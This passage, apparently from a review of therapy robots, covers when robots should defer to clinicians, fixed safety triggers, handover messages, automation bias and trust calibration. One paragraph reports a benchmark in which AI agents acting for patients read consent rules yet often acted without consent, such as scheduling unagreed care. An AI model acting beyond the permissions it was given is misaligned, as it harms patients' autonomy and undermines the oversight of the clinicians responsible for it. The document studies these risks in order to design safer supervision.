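Even a well-calibrated confidence estimate reflects only what the robot's sensors detect. A robot that can't detect a wince may be right 95 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence, yet report the same confidence for a lift that hurts the patient.

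Esteban and colleagues planned for some of these problems in DREAM. Besides letting the classifiers report failure, they designed an internal alarm for moments when the robot couldn't act because of a technical limit or an ethical problem. The alarm would switch the robot to neutral interaction and have it ask the therapist for help. They didn't want the robot to freeze, because that might look unnatural to the child. One ethical problem they considered was a robot persisting after a child has refused to cooperate.

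In 2019, the system's monitoring software kept a log and was linked to the therapist's screen, but the project still left the automatic alarm described in the 2017 design to future versions. The robot in the clinic trial therefore probably couldn't call for help by itself.

The accuracy of DREAM's expression-reading software shows why the robot would have needed to defer. The software sorted children's expressions into anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and was right 63.71 percent of the time under real-life conditions. Rival methods did worse, but the project still found it very difficult to separate the emotions because children tend to show several at once. As a rough value for *p*, 63.71 percent is above the threshold for praise but far below the one for a harder exercise. The robot might reasonably choose a cheerful tone because a child looks happy, but it shouldn't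 continue a game only because she doesn't look frightened.

The average may also overstate the software's accuracy for the expressions that matter most. Esteban and colleagues note that it detected happiness better than other expressions, so its accuracy for fear was probably lower than 63.71 percent. Four therapists who had worked with the system for about six months were positive about it overall, but they wanted more accurate recognition, among other improvements.

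### Software that learns when to defer

Machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem for more than 50 years, mostly without robots in mind. The oldest approach is the reject option, which dates to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. A program that classifies handwritten digits, for example, may decline to answer for a fixed penalty *c*, while a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. It should answer only if its confidence is above 1 − *c*. This is the rule above with *W* = 1, *I* = *c* and a human who never errs.

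A fixed penalty for rejecting a case doesn't account for who will handle it. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, which trains the program with a particular expert in mind. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, objected that this method didn't let the program adapt to the expert's strengths, and that its training objective didn't reliably lead to the best rule. They proved that, if there is no penalty for asking, the program should defer whenever its confidence in its best answer is no higher than the chance that the expert is right about that case. Adding a penalty for asking gives the rule used here.

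Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training example, the program assigns probabilities to all the ordinary answers and to deferring, and training reduces the loss

−log *q*(correct answer) − *m* log *q*(defer),

where *q* is the probability the program assigns and *m* is 1 if the expert got that example right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the second term disappears and the program has to learn the answer itself. When the expert was right, deferring also earns credit.

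Training a program together with its rule for deferring can produce a better team than adding a confidence threshold to a finished program. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with an expert who is perfect on one group of cases and a program too simple to handle both groups. The program compromises between the groups and does badly on each if it is trained alone. Training that accounts for the expert lets it concentrate on the other group and leave the expert's cases to the expert. A coaching robot might likewise learn to judge clean lifts very well and pass every lift with a twisted trunk to the physiotherapist.

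The program is hard to train for therapy because it needs many examples with both the right answer and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag tested theirs on images, offensive language and chest X-rays, in some cases with simulated experts. For a question like "should the robot have waited longer before prompting her?", the right answer is usually another therapist's opinion.

Much of the later work has improved the training objective. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) follows several attempts to find an objective that leads to the best rule given unlimited data and also finds a perfect division of cases when a limited program can achieve one. Other work addresses choosing among several people, which is closer to home therapy. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the program adds each expert's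 consultation fee to that expert's expected error and picks the expert with the lowest total. The method in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) estimates each expert's chance of being right separately and can also account for costs.

When the patient winces in the kitchen, the robot can ask him, his wife or the physiotherapist. With invented figures and *W* = 100, asking the patient carries a penalty of 1 and he misjudges his own pain 8 percent of the time, for a total of 9. Fetching his wife carries a penalty of 5 and she errs 20 percent of the time, for a total of 25. The total for reaching the physiotherapist is still 55. Stopping carries a penalty of 10, so asking the patient is only slightly better, but the robot should do it. If he tends to call everything "fine" because he wants to finish, and so errs more than 9 percent of the time, the robot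 should stop without asking.

### Robots that ask when several options remain

A different approach leaves the program's confidence as it is and corrects for its errors afterwards. Conformal prediction uses a set of past cases with known answers to work out how many options a program must keep open to include the right one as often as the user wants. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to robots that plan with a large language model. Their method, KnowNo, works as follows:

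1. The language model lists four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model gives each option a confidence score.
3. The software discards every option below a threshold that it has worked out from past cases.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a human to choose.

The threshold in step 3 is simple to calculate. Suppose a clinic has 19 past moments from drum games, each with a therapist's verdict, and wants the software to keep the right answer among its options at least 90 percent of the time. For each moment, the software subtracts the confidence it gave the right answer from 1, so a higher score means it did worse. It sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 18th, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the software keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.25.

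This would have changed what happened when the girl reached for the drum and stopped herself. A threshold of 0.25 would have kept both of the classifiers' readings, reaching at 0.60 and waiting at 0.30, so the robot would have asked the therapist whether the girl had waited.

Meeting the guarantee can require the robot to ask many questions. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the robot knew. With a target of 75 percent, it completed 74 percent of 50 trials, against 38 percent for a robot that never asked. But it asked for help at 58 percent of the steps and in 92 percent of the trials. In a kitchen task, the method still reached its target with a weaker language model, but the robot asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67. A therapist might reasonably prefer to operate a robot manually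 if it asked this often.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that therapy often doesn't meet. The past cases must resemble the new ones, the human must answer correctly, and the robot must perceive the scene correctly and be able to do what it has chosen. A child's tenth session may differ a lot from her first. The guarantee also holds on average over all cases, not for each kind of case. If a child is upset at 5 percent of the moments in a session, a robot could be right 95 percent of the time and wrong every time she is upset. A clinic would need to calibrate separately for the moments it worries about, and it has the fewest examples of those.

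Later work has addressed some of these conditions. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish between a robot not knowing what a person wants and not being able to do it. Their robot predicts the results of several possible movements, and a model that interprets images and text compares them with the instruction. If one result fits, the robot acts. If several fit, it asks a question, and if none does, it requests a human demonstration or correction. The team reports a 30 percent improvement in ambiguous situations over earlier methods that accepted the model's confidence without checking it. An exercise robot needs to make a similar distinction. It can ask a patient which arm he wanted to start with, but if his thick jumper hides his elbow from the camera, asking what he wants won't help.

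The requirement that new cases resemble old ones has proved harder to relax. *INSIGHT* (2025), which trains software to predict when a robot arm needs help, notes that the conformal guarantee formally holds only if the data for tuning, calibration and testing all come from the same source. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) adds that calibration depends on how the robot chooses its actions. A robot that learns from its therapist's corrections changes its behaviour, so its earlier calibration gradually becomes invalid. Reweighting the old cases can correct for this, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the necessary weights are hard to calculate in practice. It instead starts with a policy known to be safe and limits how far the new policy may depart from it. That would suit a clinic that wants a robot to start with a script its therapists trust and learn slowly from there.

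None of these methods seems to have decided when a robot should defer during a live therapy session. The closest work is on when to ask people for labels. *Multi-modal Active Learning From Human Data* (2019) used recordings of autistic children in single sessions of about 25 minutes with a NAO robot, and trained software to choose which moments a human should label for the child's engagement. With between five and 100 labels allowed, the software largely outperformed simpler ways of choosing. *Modeling Engagement in Long-Term, In-Home Socially Assistive Robot Interventions for Children* (2020) suggested that a therapist or caregiver could supply such labels after each session at home, but noted that nobody had yet validated the idea in long-term use. Asking afterwards avoids interrupting the session and improves the robot's next estimate of *p*, but it comes too late to change a decision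 that has already affected the child.

### Triggers that need no confidence estimate

For a few events, the robot should follow a fixed response, which the therapist can write in advance, rather than weigh probabilities. In these cases a wrong decision could do serious harm, a pause would do little, and the events are too rare for anyone to have checked whether the robot's confidence is accurate.

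| Event | What the robot does at once | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The patient reports pain | Stops the exercise and tells him to lower and rest the arm | The physiotherapist, for that exercise |
| The child cries or covers her ears | Goes quiet and keeps its arms still | The therapist in the room |
| The patient refuses | Drops the request | The patient for now, and the therapist for the plan |
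| Someone falls | Ends the session and calls for help | Whoever can reach the person first |
| The patient says that someone is hurting them | Asks no probing questions and makes no promise of secrecy | A professional named in advance |

The last row needs a named professional because the usual supervisor may be the wrong person to tell. If the girl says that her father hits her, a message to the tablet her father is holding could put her in danger. The robot can refer most questions to whoever is supervising, but the clinic has to decide before the first session who will receive a report like this.

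For two and a half years, a heart clinic in Bogotá used preset heart-rate limits to determine when a robot should call staff. In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World*, Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues (2021) assigned 15 patients to train on a treadmill with a NAO robot beside them and 15 to train without one. Before each session, a doctor entered two limits. If the patient's heart rate passed the lower limit, the robot asked whether he felt well and called the staff if he didn't. If it passed the upper limit, the robot called them without asking.

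The staff calculated the upper limit with the Karvonen formula:

limit = (maximum rate − resting rate) × intended effort + resting rate.

For a patient with a maximum heart rate of 150 beats a minute, a resting rate of 70 and an intended effort of 60 percent, the formula gives a heart rate of (150 − 70) × 0.6 + 70 = 118 beats a minute. The clinicians exercise their judgement through the formula and the effort they choose, and the robot only has to compare two numbers.

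The robot also asked patients every seven minutes to rate their exertion on a scale from 6 to 20. If the rating was above 12 but the heart rate was healthy, it asked the patient to confirm. If both were too high, it called the staff. Asking for confirmation filters out accidental entries, but it risks playing down the complaint of a patient who feels very unwell with a normal pulse. The patient could also press an emergency button on the tablet, which didn't depend on the sensors.

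A robot with fixed triggers doesn't have to estimate its confidence, but it still has to detect the event. In some of the Bogotá sessions, a malfunctioning robot called the staff repeatedly. The clinicians still valued the alarm, perhaps because they were already in the room and could quickly see that the patient was well. False alarms do more harm at home. Suppose one session in 100 includes a real emergency, which the robot always detects, and one in 20 of the others sets off a false alarm. Only about one alarm in six is then real, and a caregiver who has rushed to five false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alarm. Signals that the patient gives on purpose, such as pressing a button or saying "stop", produce fewer false alarms than software that interprets his face, but they fail if he is unable or too proud to use them.

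### What the supervisor needs to know

When the robot defers, the person who takes over has little time to decide and often hasn't seen what led up to that point. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes the problem as a split between two incomplete accounts. System records are exact and timestamped, but they leave out conversation, intentions and anything the designers didn't think to measure. The report from whoever is handing over can fill some of the gaps but can also be wrong. If the next person gets too little from either, they lose time reconstructing the state of the task.

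A therapy robot has the same problem more severely, because its report comes from its own records. It can report that lift eight took four seconds and that the man leaned back, but not that he winced if no sensor detected it. A good message should therefore separate what the robot measured from what it inferred, so that the physiotherapist knows which part to doubt.

*Agentic Metacognition* (2025), which concerns office software, proposes that a handover should include the history so far, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task at the moment of failure. It also proposes a short account of what the program was trying to do, which trigger went off and why. All of that would be useful to a physiotherapist reviewing a problem a few days later. The therapist beside the drum has no time for it, because even thirty words take around eight seconds to read, and she isn't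 looking at the child while she reads.

The message should therefore depend on who gets it and when they must act. The therapist in the room needs a short message and two buttons for the answer: "She reached, then stopped. Did she wait?" The wife needs to know what has already happened and what she may do: "He says his shoulder hurts. The cup lift is off until Thursday. Please check on him." The physiotherapist needs the last few lifts on video, the man's pain rating, the exercises he had done beforehand and the limits in force at the time.

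Kawai and colleagues' prompts were closer to the first kind. The operator could hear the conversation and saw a live picture of the user, a transcript and a bar that grew with each second of silence. Each prompt gave one or two reasons for appearing. The researchers chose simple conditions over a more sophisticated model of engagement so that the operator would know exactly why the system was asking for help. It is harder to give such a reason when a robot defers because of a learned confidence score, since a therapist can't tell from a score of 0.81 where to look.

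We don't yet know how long a therapist needs to catch up on what is happening, but the time must differ between someone at the table and someone who has just come in from another room. Designers can at least give more notice. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) proposes software that plans ahead to predict when a car will need its driver, so that the warning comes earlier. A therapy robot can also give early warning. If the man's last three lifts have each been slower than the one before, the robot can call his wife while he rests between sets rather than halfway through a painful lift. If the script is about to lengthen the robot's turn at the drum for the first time, the therapist can decide on the change before the round begins.

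The robot also needs a signal that someone has taken over. In Bogotá, it repeated its call until a staff member touched its head. The touch showed that someone had arrived, but not that they had decided the patient could go on. A robot that resumed at the first touch might encourage a dizzy man to walk faster while the nurse was still taking his pulse. The robot should continue its holding behaviour until the person who took the decision tells it to resume, change the activity or end the session.

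## Trust in the robot, too much and too little

When the robot calls the stroke patient's wife in from the garden, she has to decide how much to trust it. On most days it doesn't call, and she assumes without much thought that nothing is wrong. That is reasonable if the robot detects most signs of pain, but if it detects hardly any, her husband is exercising unsupervised without either of them knowing.

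### What calibrated trust means

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude towards something that may help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and undertrust when it falls short. Trust affects a patient only when somebody acts on it, so calibrated trust in therapy means relying on the robot for a task about as much as its reliability at that task justifies.

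A single level of trust rarely suits all of a robot's functions. Suppose the home-exercise robot counts 99 out of 100 lifts correctly and detects 80 out of 100 trunk leans and 30 out of 100 winces. If the wife trusts it about 70 percent for everything, its average across the three, she will recount lifts unnecessarily and miss most of the winces. Lee and See used the word "specificity" for trust that distinguishes between a system's functions. The wife would need to trust the robot almost completely to count lifts and only slightly to detect pain.

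Borenstein, Wagner and Howard (2018), in *Overtrust of Pediatric Health-Care Robots*, adapted the definition to machines that can injure people. In their account, people overtrust a robot if they accept a risk because they think the robot can do something it can't, or if they accept too much risk because they expect it to limit the danger. The wife overtrusts the robot if she stays in the garden because she thinks it recognises winces. Her husband overtrusts it if he pushes through a tenth lift because he expects it to stop him before he hurts himself.

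### Using the robot, following its advice and leaving it alone with a patient

A therapist who says "I trust the robot" may mean that they would use it in a session, follow its advice, or leave it alone with a patient. They can have good reasons to trust it in one of these ways and not another. A physiotherapist might happily use a robot to demonstrate leg raises but ignore its advice on whether a child is ready for a harder exercise. Leaving the robot alone with a patient requires confidence in more than its ability to lead exercises, because a robot that does this perfectly may still be unable to detect that the patient has fallen.

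A hospital study in Melbourne shows how far the answers can differ. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (Martí Carrillo, Butchart and colleagues, 2017) describes a NAO robot programmed to lead children, most of them with cerebral palsy, through prescribed exercises for up to half an hour. The robot demonstrated each exercise, joined in, encouraged the child and offered a dance or a joke as a reward. It led the usual exercises in nine of 14 sessions. Of the other five, only one failed because of an unrecoverable system error, and another ended because the child would not cooperate. Four physiotherapists and four parents then rated statements about the robot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

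| Statement | Physiotherapists | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is useful in children's therapy | 5, 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| I think I'll use it in the next sessions | 4, 4, 3, 4 | Not asked |
| I would trust its advice | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 5, 5 |
| I would follow its advice | 3, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 5, 5, 4 |
| It would be convenient when the physiotherapist is absent | Not asked | 4, 5, 5, 3 |
| I know enough about it to use it well | 4, 3, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |

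The physiotherapists wanted to use the robot but did not particularly trust its advice. Whether a survey recorded them as trusting or sceptical would therefore depend on whether it covered only the robot's usefulness or only its advice. The parents trusted the advice far more, averaging 4.75 against the physiotherapists' 2.5. Martí Carrillo and colleagues caution that parents may have been expressing trust in the therapist who brought the robot in and in the hospital that allowed the study. The physiotherapists had only brief contact with the robot.

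The parents' ratings are more worrying because the robot did not monitor the child's movements. It picked its instructions at random from five phrases for each exercise, so it might tell a child to lift higher when she already had. One therapist told a child, "See! NAO is also asking you to lift your bottom higher", which credited the robot with an observation it hadn't made. Younger patients behaved as if it were listening and responding to them. The parent who gave the lowest possible rating for knowing enough about the robot gave the highest ratings for trusting and following its advice.

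This doesn't prove that the parents overtrusted it. "Keep your knee straight" is good advice for most children doing a leg raise, and a parent could sensibly follow it. A parent would be mistaken to take the phrase as a comment on the child's last attempt, but the questionnaire didn't ask how parents understood it.

The study also did not cover whether anyone would leave a child alone with the robot. A parent who finds it convenient when the physiotherapist is absent may still intend to sit beside it. Ronit Feingold Polak and Shelly Levy-Tzedek, in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy*, ask whether it is medically responsible to leave a stroke patient in a room with an autonomous robot, but they had tested their own robot only with healthy adults.

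The four therapists whom DREAM questioned about its system also commented mostly on how usable it was. Their average scores on a five-point scale were 4.1 for usefulness, 4.2 for ease of use, 3.8 for ease of learning and 3.6 for satisfaction. Averages from four people can mislead. The satisfaction scores ranged from 2.4 to 4.0, so three therapists must have given 4.0 and the fourth 2.4. The therapists also described the system as safe, but no published score measures how readily they accepted its proposals, which is what the override depends on.

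### Parents and a robot their child wears

Borenstein and colleagues ran a larger survey about a different kind of machine, the robotic exoskeleton, which a child wears and which moves the child's limbs. Of the 97 parents of children with movement disabilities they questioned, about 62 percent would typically or completely trust their child to handle a risky situation, such as climbing stairs, while wearing one. Exoskeletons at the time could support little more than slow walking under controlled conditions, and one manufacturer warned against using them on stairs.

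Borenstein and colleagues conclude that parents may overtrust the device. However, they acknowledge that the question asked about trust in the child, and a parent may have had good reason to think a cautious nine-year-old would stay off the stairs. They recruited respondents through Facebook over two days, and about two-thirds had a master's or other advanced degree. The answers are also predictions and may not match how parents would behave.

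In a later survey, 78 clinicians answered similar questions and averaged 2.4 on a five-point trust scale, compared with the parents' 3.5. But the clinicians rated their trust in a child's safe use of the device outside the clinic, while the parents rated their trust in it in risky situations. Experience also complicates the comparison. Parents whose child had used an exoskeleton averaged 3.8, and other parents 2.8. Among people with no experience of the device, parents and clinicians did not differ significantly. Familiarity may have taught parents what an exoskeleton can do, or only made them comfortable with it. Parents who already trusted such devices may also have been more willing to let their child try one.

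For socially assistive robots, Borenstein and colleagues raise a concern but present no data. They worry that parents might let a humanoid robot set a child's exercise routine even when the child shows signs of distress, or might wrongly believe that the robot can tell better than they can when to end a session. In the arm-exercise case, the wife would make that second mistake if she saw her husband rubbing his shoulder and waited for the robot to react.

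### What patients believe about the robot

The best-known demonstration of overtrust in a robot took place outside therapy. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a meeting room, and half of them saw it go the wrong way first. When artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded, all 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they had come in. The robot carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, so people may have been trusting the institution that put it there as much as the robot itself. A hospital endorses a robot in much the same way when it brings one to a child's bedside.

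Howard also worked on an experiment closer to rehabilitation. In *Would You Trust a Robot Therapist?*, Xu, Bryant and Howard (2018) randomly assigned 20 participants to receive corrective feedback from a robot or a human during a therapy exercise, and found comparable trust in both. Ross and colleagues, however, report that overall trust was higher with the robot. They also report that 10 percent inwardly questioned its guidance, which would be only one or two people.

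A sample this small can't establish that patients trust robots and humans equally. Equal trust would be calibrated only if the robot's corrections were as good as the therapist's. Patients aren't at fault for following sound guidance without question, so to detect overtrust, an experimenter has to make the robot give some wrong guidance and see who follows it, as Robinette's team did. With stroke patients, the error would have to be harmless, such as announcing six lifts when the patient had done five.

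Children may trust a robot for reasons that have nothing to do with its competence. Zachary Henkel and colleagues, also in the workshop proceedings, had humans or humanoid robots interview children aged eight to 12 about bullying at school. Afterwards a researcher asked the children what they thought of the interviewer. Of the 39 who had talked to a robot, 19 brought up, without prompting, things like privacy, not being judged, trust or helpful knowledge, and all of them did so favourably. One said of the robot, "I would tell her everything." Among the 47 children with a human interviewer, 19 percent brought up such things, two of them unfavourably. (The paper prints the count as 38 of 47, but nine of 47 fits both the percentage and the reported significance test, so 38 is probably the number who did not.)

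*User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy* (Henkel, Baugus and colleagues, 2019) describes how two researchers in another room followed each interview through three cameras and three microphones. One chose what the interviewer would say next, and the other typed the child's answers into a database. Human interviewers worked from the same script on a hidden teleprompter, which makes the comparison between robot and human interviewers fairer. Parents had consented to the recording and the children had agreed to it, but a child who believed that the robot would keep a secret was still mistaken about who was listening.

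This kind of overtrust can both help and expose a child. Researchers at the University of Cambridge suggest that children may confide in a small robot because they feel they won't get into trouble for what they say. In their study, children who might have had wellbeing concerns gave more negative answers to a questionnaire when the robot asked the questions, possibly because they were being more honest. A therapist would want to hear those answers, but the child has the right to know that the therapist will hear them, particularly if the answers concern a parent.

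In *Designing Social Robots for Inclusive Child Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), focus groups of people who support children with language disorders or children displaced from their homes noted that children come to trust robots fairly easily. They saw a risk that children would become attached to the robot, especially those with poor connections to adults. They advised stating plainly what the robot is for and introducing it as neither a person nor a pet. The five-year-old at the drum could be told, "This is a machine that plays drum games. Your therapist can see what it sees," though it is unclear how much of this a child that age would understand.

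### Automation bias and an override that exists on paper

Under supervised autonomy, the therapist can override the robot's proposals, but whether this works depends on how much the therapist trusts the robot. A therapist with automation bias may stop checking the proposals and let the robot correct a girl who has just stopped herself from hitting a drum. The override also doesn't help when the sensors miss a wince, because the proposal on the screen looks normal.

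In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues measured the effect of missing alerts on students who monitored a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid. Students with the aid had in effect learned to wait for its alerts. When it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had never had an aid and so had to watch the instruments themselves.

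Clinicians can also trust automated advice too much. Borenstein and colleagues cite a systematic review which found that occasional incorrect advice can lead expert users to reverse their own decisions. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored about 73 percent on average, compared with about 85 percent for the others.

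Therapists might do better than the doctors because they can see the child and may find a wrong proposal obvious, whereas the doctors had only a written case to check the suggestion against. But they might do worse because they have a few seconds to judge each proposal while looking after a five-year-old, and the doctors had 75 minutes for six cases with no other duties. The experiment suggests that training people in AI won't by itself protect them from following wrong suggestions.

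The bias also grows as the robot improves. In the earlier calculation of missed proposals, better software gave no benefit once the therapist's attention had declined correspondingly. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found a related effect in 2005 when they asked people to search for objects in cluttered images. Searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. They gave up each search sooner because they so seldom found anything, not because they had become lazy about the task in general. A supervisor who sees one unsuitable proposal in a hundred is in the same position, and telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help.

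### What happens to the therapist's own skill

A supervisor can catch the robot's mistakes only if they can still do the task themselves. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without the AI.

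The study compared two periods and did not randomise doctors to use the AI, so something else may have changed between the periods, such as the patients or the number of examinations each doctor had to do each day. A fall of six percentage points in a few months is still large for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The result applies best to therapy in which the robot watches and judges the patient's movements. If software judges every lift for a year, a physiotherapist may become slower to see that a patient is using his trunk to help his arm. In the drum game, a therapist who waits for the software to classify each attempt may stop noticing the pause in the girl's hand. Therapists have much less exposure to the robot, though, and one who supervises it for two sessions a week and treats other patients by hand gets plenty of practice. The people most at risk are probably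 new therapists whose first patients all use a robot, and the wife at home, who never learned to judge a lift and so has no skill to fall back on.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Nobody appears to have tested any of the following remedies with therapists supervising a robot, so the evidence comes from other work with automation.

The obvious remedy is to tell supervisors how often the robot errs at each task. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach found in 2019 that a program's stated accuracy affected how much people trusted it, but that the effect depended on the accuracy they then saw. This is a problem if the robot is good at common tasks and bad at rare ones. After watching it count 500 lifts correctly, the wife may forget that the leaflet said it was poor at detecting pain. The figure for pain will also be imprecise. If the robot missed seven of the ten winces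 in a clinic's checks, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. A warning in the leaflet such as "do not rely on it to notice pain" would be better than a figure of 70 percent.

Explanations have not reliably helped people judge when to trust an automated aid. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people who learned why an aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians suggestions from a deliberately biased AI model. The suggestions cut the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did not significantly help. Explanations also take time to read, so they are more likely to help in the physiotherapist's weekly review than during a session.

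Showing the software's uncertainty seems to help people judge when to trust it more than it improves their decisions. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found in 2020 that a confidence score helped people tell when to trust a program's predictions but didn't make their final answers more accurate, partly because they knew little that the program didn't. Therapists usually know things about the patient that the software doesn't, so their decisions might improve more. A tablet could highlight only the doubtful proposals, so that therapists could spot them without reading. The danger is that therapists would then stop checking the rest, including proposals that are wrong because no sensor registered a wince.

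A clinic could instead have the therapist make a judgment before seeing the software's suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong suggestions when they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it than when the suggestion came with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. Having to judge first would be intolerable for every "well done", but a therapist could reasonably enter their own view before seeing the robot's proposal to lengthen the girl's wait.

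There is better evidence for planting errors deliberately. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they catch. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still followed false advice.

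The software could occasionally show an unsuitable proposal on the therapist's tablet and, if the therapist did not object, withdraw it before it reached the child. The clinic could then estimate the share of unsuitable proposals that the therapist misses, for which the earlier calculations used an invented figure. A precise estimate takes many tests. If a therapist misses four of 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from 6 to 44 percent. With 20 misses in 100, the range narrows to between 13 and 29 percent, but 100 tests would take 50 sessions at two per session. The tests also make errors more common, which should itself improve the therapist's attention. The therapist has to know that tests will occur, and a robot that learns from corrections must leave the tests out of its stored cases.

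Regular practice without the robot is the natural way to counter loss of skill, and research on pilots gives a partial guide to what therapists should practise. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and took away the automation they normally used. The pilots still flew fairly well by hand, but had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. By analogy, a therapist probably won't forget how to play a drum game, but may get worse at deciding from moment to moment whether to prompt or wait. A session without the robot every few weeks would exercise that judgement, though the evidence doesn't establish how often is enough.

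### When the supervisor trusts too little

Most of these remedies make people more suspicious, which can lead a therapist to replace suitable proposals. The therapist then does work that the robot was supposed to remove, and may choose a worse action. In the earlier example, ten of the robot's 200 proposals were unsuitable, and two of those reached the child. If the therapist also replaces one in five of the 190 suitable proposals, they have to choose 38 more actions by hand. If one in ten of those hurried choices is wrong, the therapist introduces about four unsuitable actions, twice as many as they failed to catch.

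Undertrust can come from a lack of information. In Melbourne, therapists laid the robot on its back for floor exercises because nobody had told them it could lie down by itself. Martí Carrillo and colleagues proposed clearer instructions and training. Laying the robot down took little time, but a therapist who didn't know what the software could recognise would have to give extra attention to every proposal the robot made.

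Patients lose trust too, and they can stop exercising. In Feingold Polak and Levy-Tzedek's experiments, 60 healthy adults arranged coloured cups to match a picture. Pepper sometimes told people to go faster when they were already going as fast as they could, and they became frustrated with themselves or with the robot. In Melbourne, children were confused when the robot's count of repetitions no longer matched their own. A stroke patient told to go faster after his best lift of the week has good reason to discount the robot's next remark, even a correct one about his shoulder.

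To reduce this kind of undertrust, the robot can report only how many lifts the man did, which he can check against his own count, and leave him to rate his own performance, as the therapists in Bristol suggested.

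## Whose instructions the robot should follow

The robot also has to judge how far to trust the people who instruct it. When a stroke patient's wife tells it to have her husband do ten more lifts, the software has to treat this as an order, a suggestion or a mistake. She may have spoken to the physiotherapist that morning, or she may only want him to recover faster.

A robot's trust in a person is an estimate of that person's competence, attention and standing for a given decision. Competence means knowing enough to decide, attention means having noticed what matters at that moment, and standing means having the right to make the decision. The wife is competent to say that her husband looks tired and has the standing to end the session, but she has neither the competence nor the standing to raise his limit.

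The robot's estimate of how trustworthy a person is involves no feeling. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) quotes a common definition of trust between people, a willingness to be vulnerable to what someone else does, and calls the software version "emulated". A therapy robot isn't vulnerable in that sense, because the patient bears the risk of a bad instruction. A low estimate also doesn't imply that the person has bad intentions. Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* points out that people sometimes try to deceive robots, but also give them confused orders or don't pay attention.

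*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) summarises five tests that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed for a robot that receives an order. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether doing it would break a norm. IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* explains the fourth test as whether the robot believes that the speaker has the authority to give the order. The wife's ten lifts pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. None of the five tests checks whether the person giving the order is paying attention, so a therapist's slip of the finger could pass them all.

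A person's standing, meaning what they may decide, is the easiest part to get right because the clinic can write it down in advance. The robot then has to recognise who is speaking. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, includes tests of whether a robot changes what it does and discloses depending on who is asking. If a robot can't tell the wife's voice from the physiotherapist's, it shouldn't let anyone raise a limit by voice.

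If a language model runs the robot, putting the list of permissions in its instructions may not be enough. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested software agents that act as advocates for patients. In 76 percent of runs the agents read the guidance on when they needed consent, yet they often acted without consent, for example by scheduling care the patient hadn't agreed to. An agent that missed a permission in one run usually missed it again. These agents weren't robots, but the result is a reason to have ordinary program code check permissions.

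### Models of a robot's trust in people

A person's competence and attention are harder to specify in advance, and a few researchers have tried to make robots estimate people's reliability from experience. In *Would a robot trust you?*, Vinanzi, Patacchiola and colleagues (2019) had a robot judge its human informants using a model of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. They tested it with an experiment from child psychology in which an informant points either to where a sticker is hidden or, deceptively, to the wrong place. The robot learned whom to believe much as children do.

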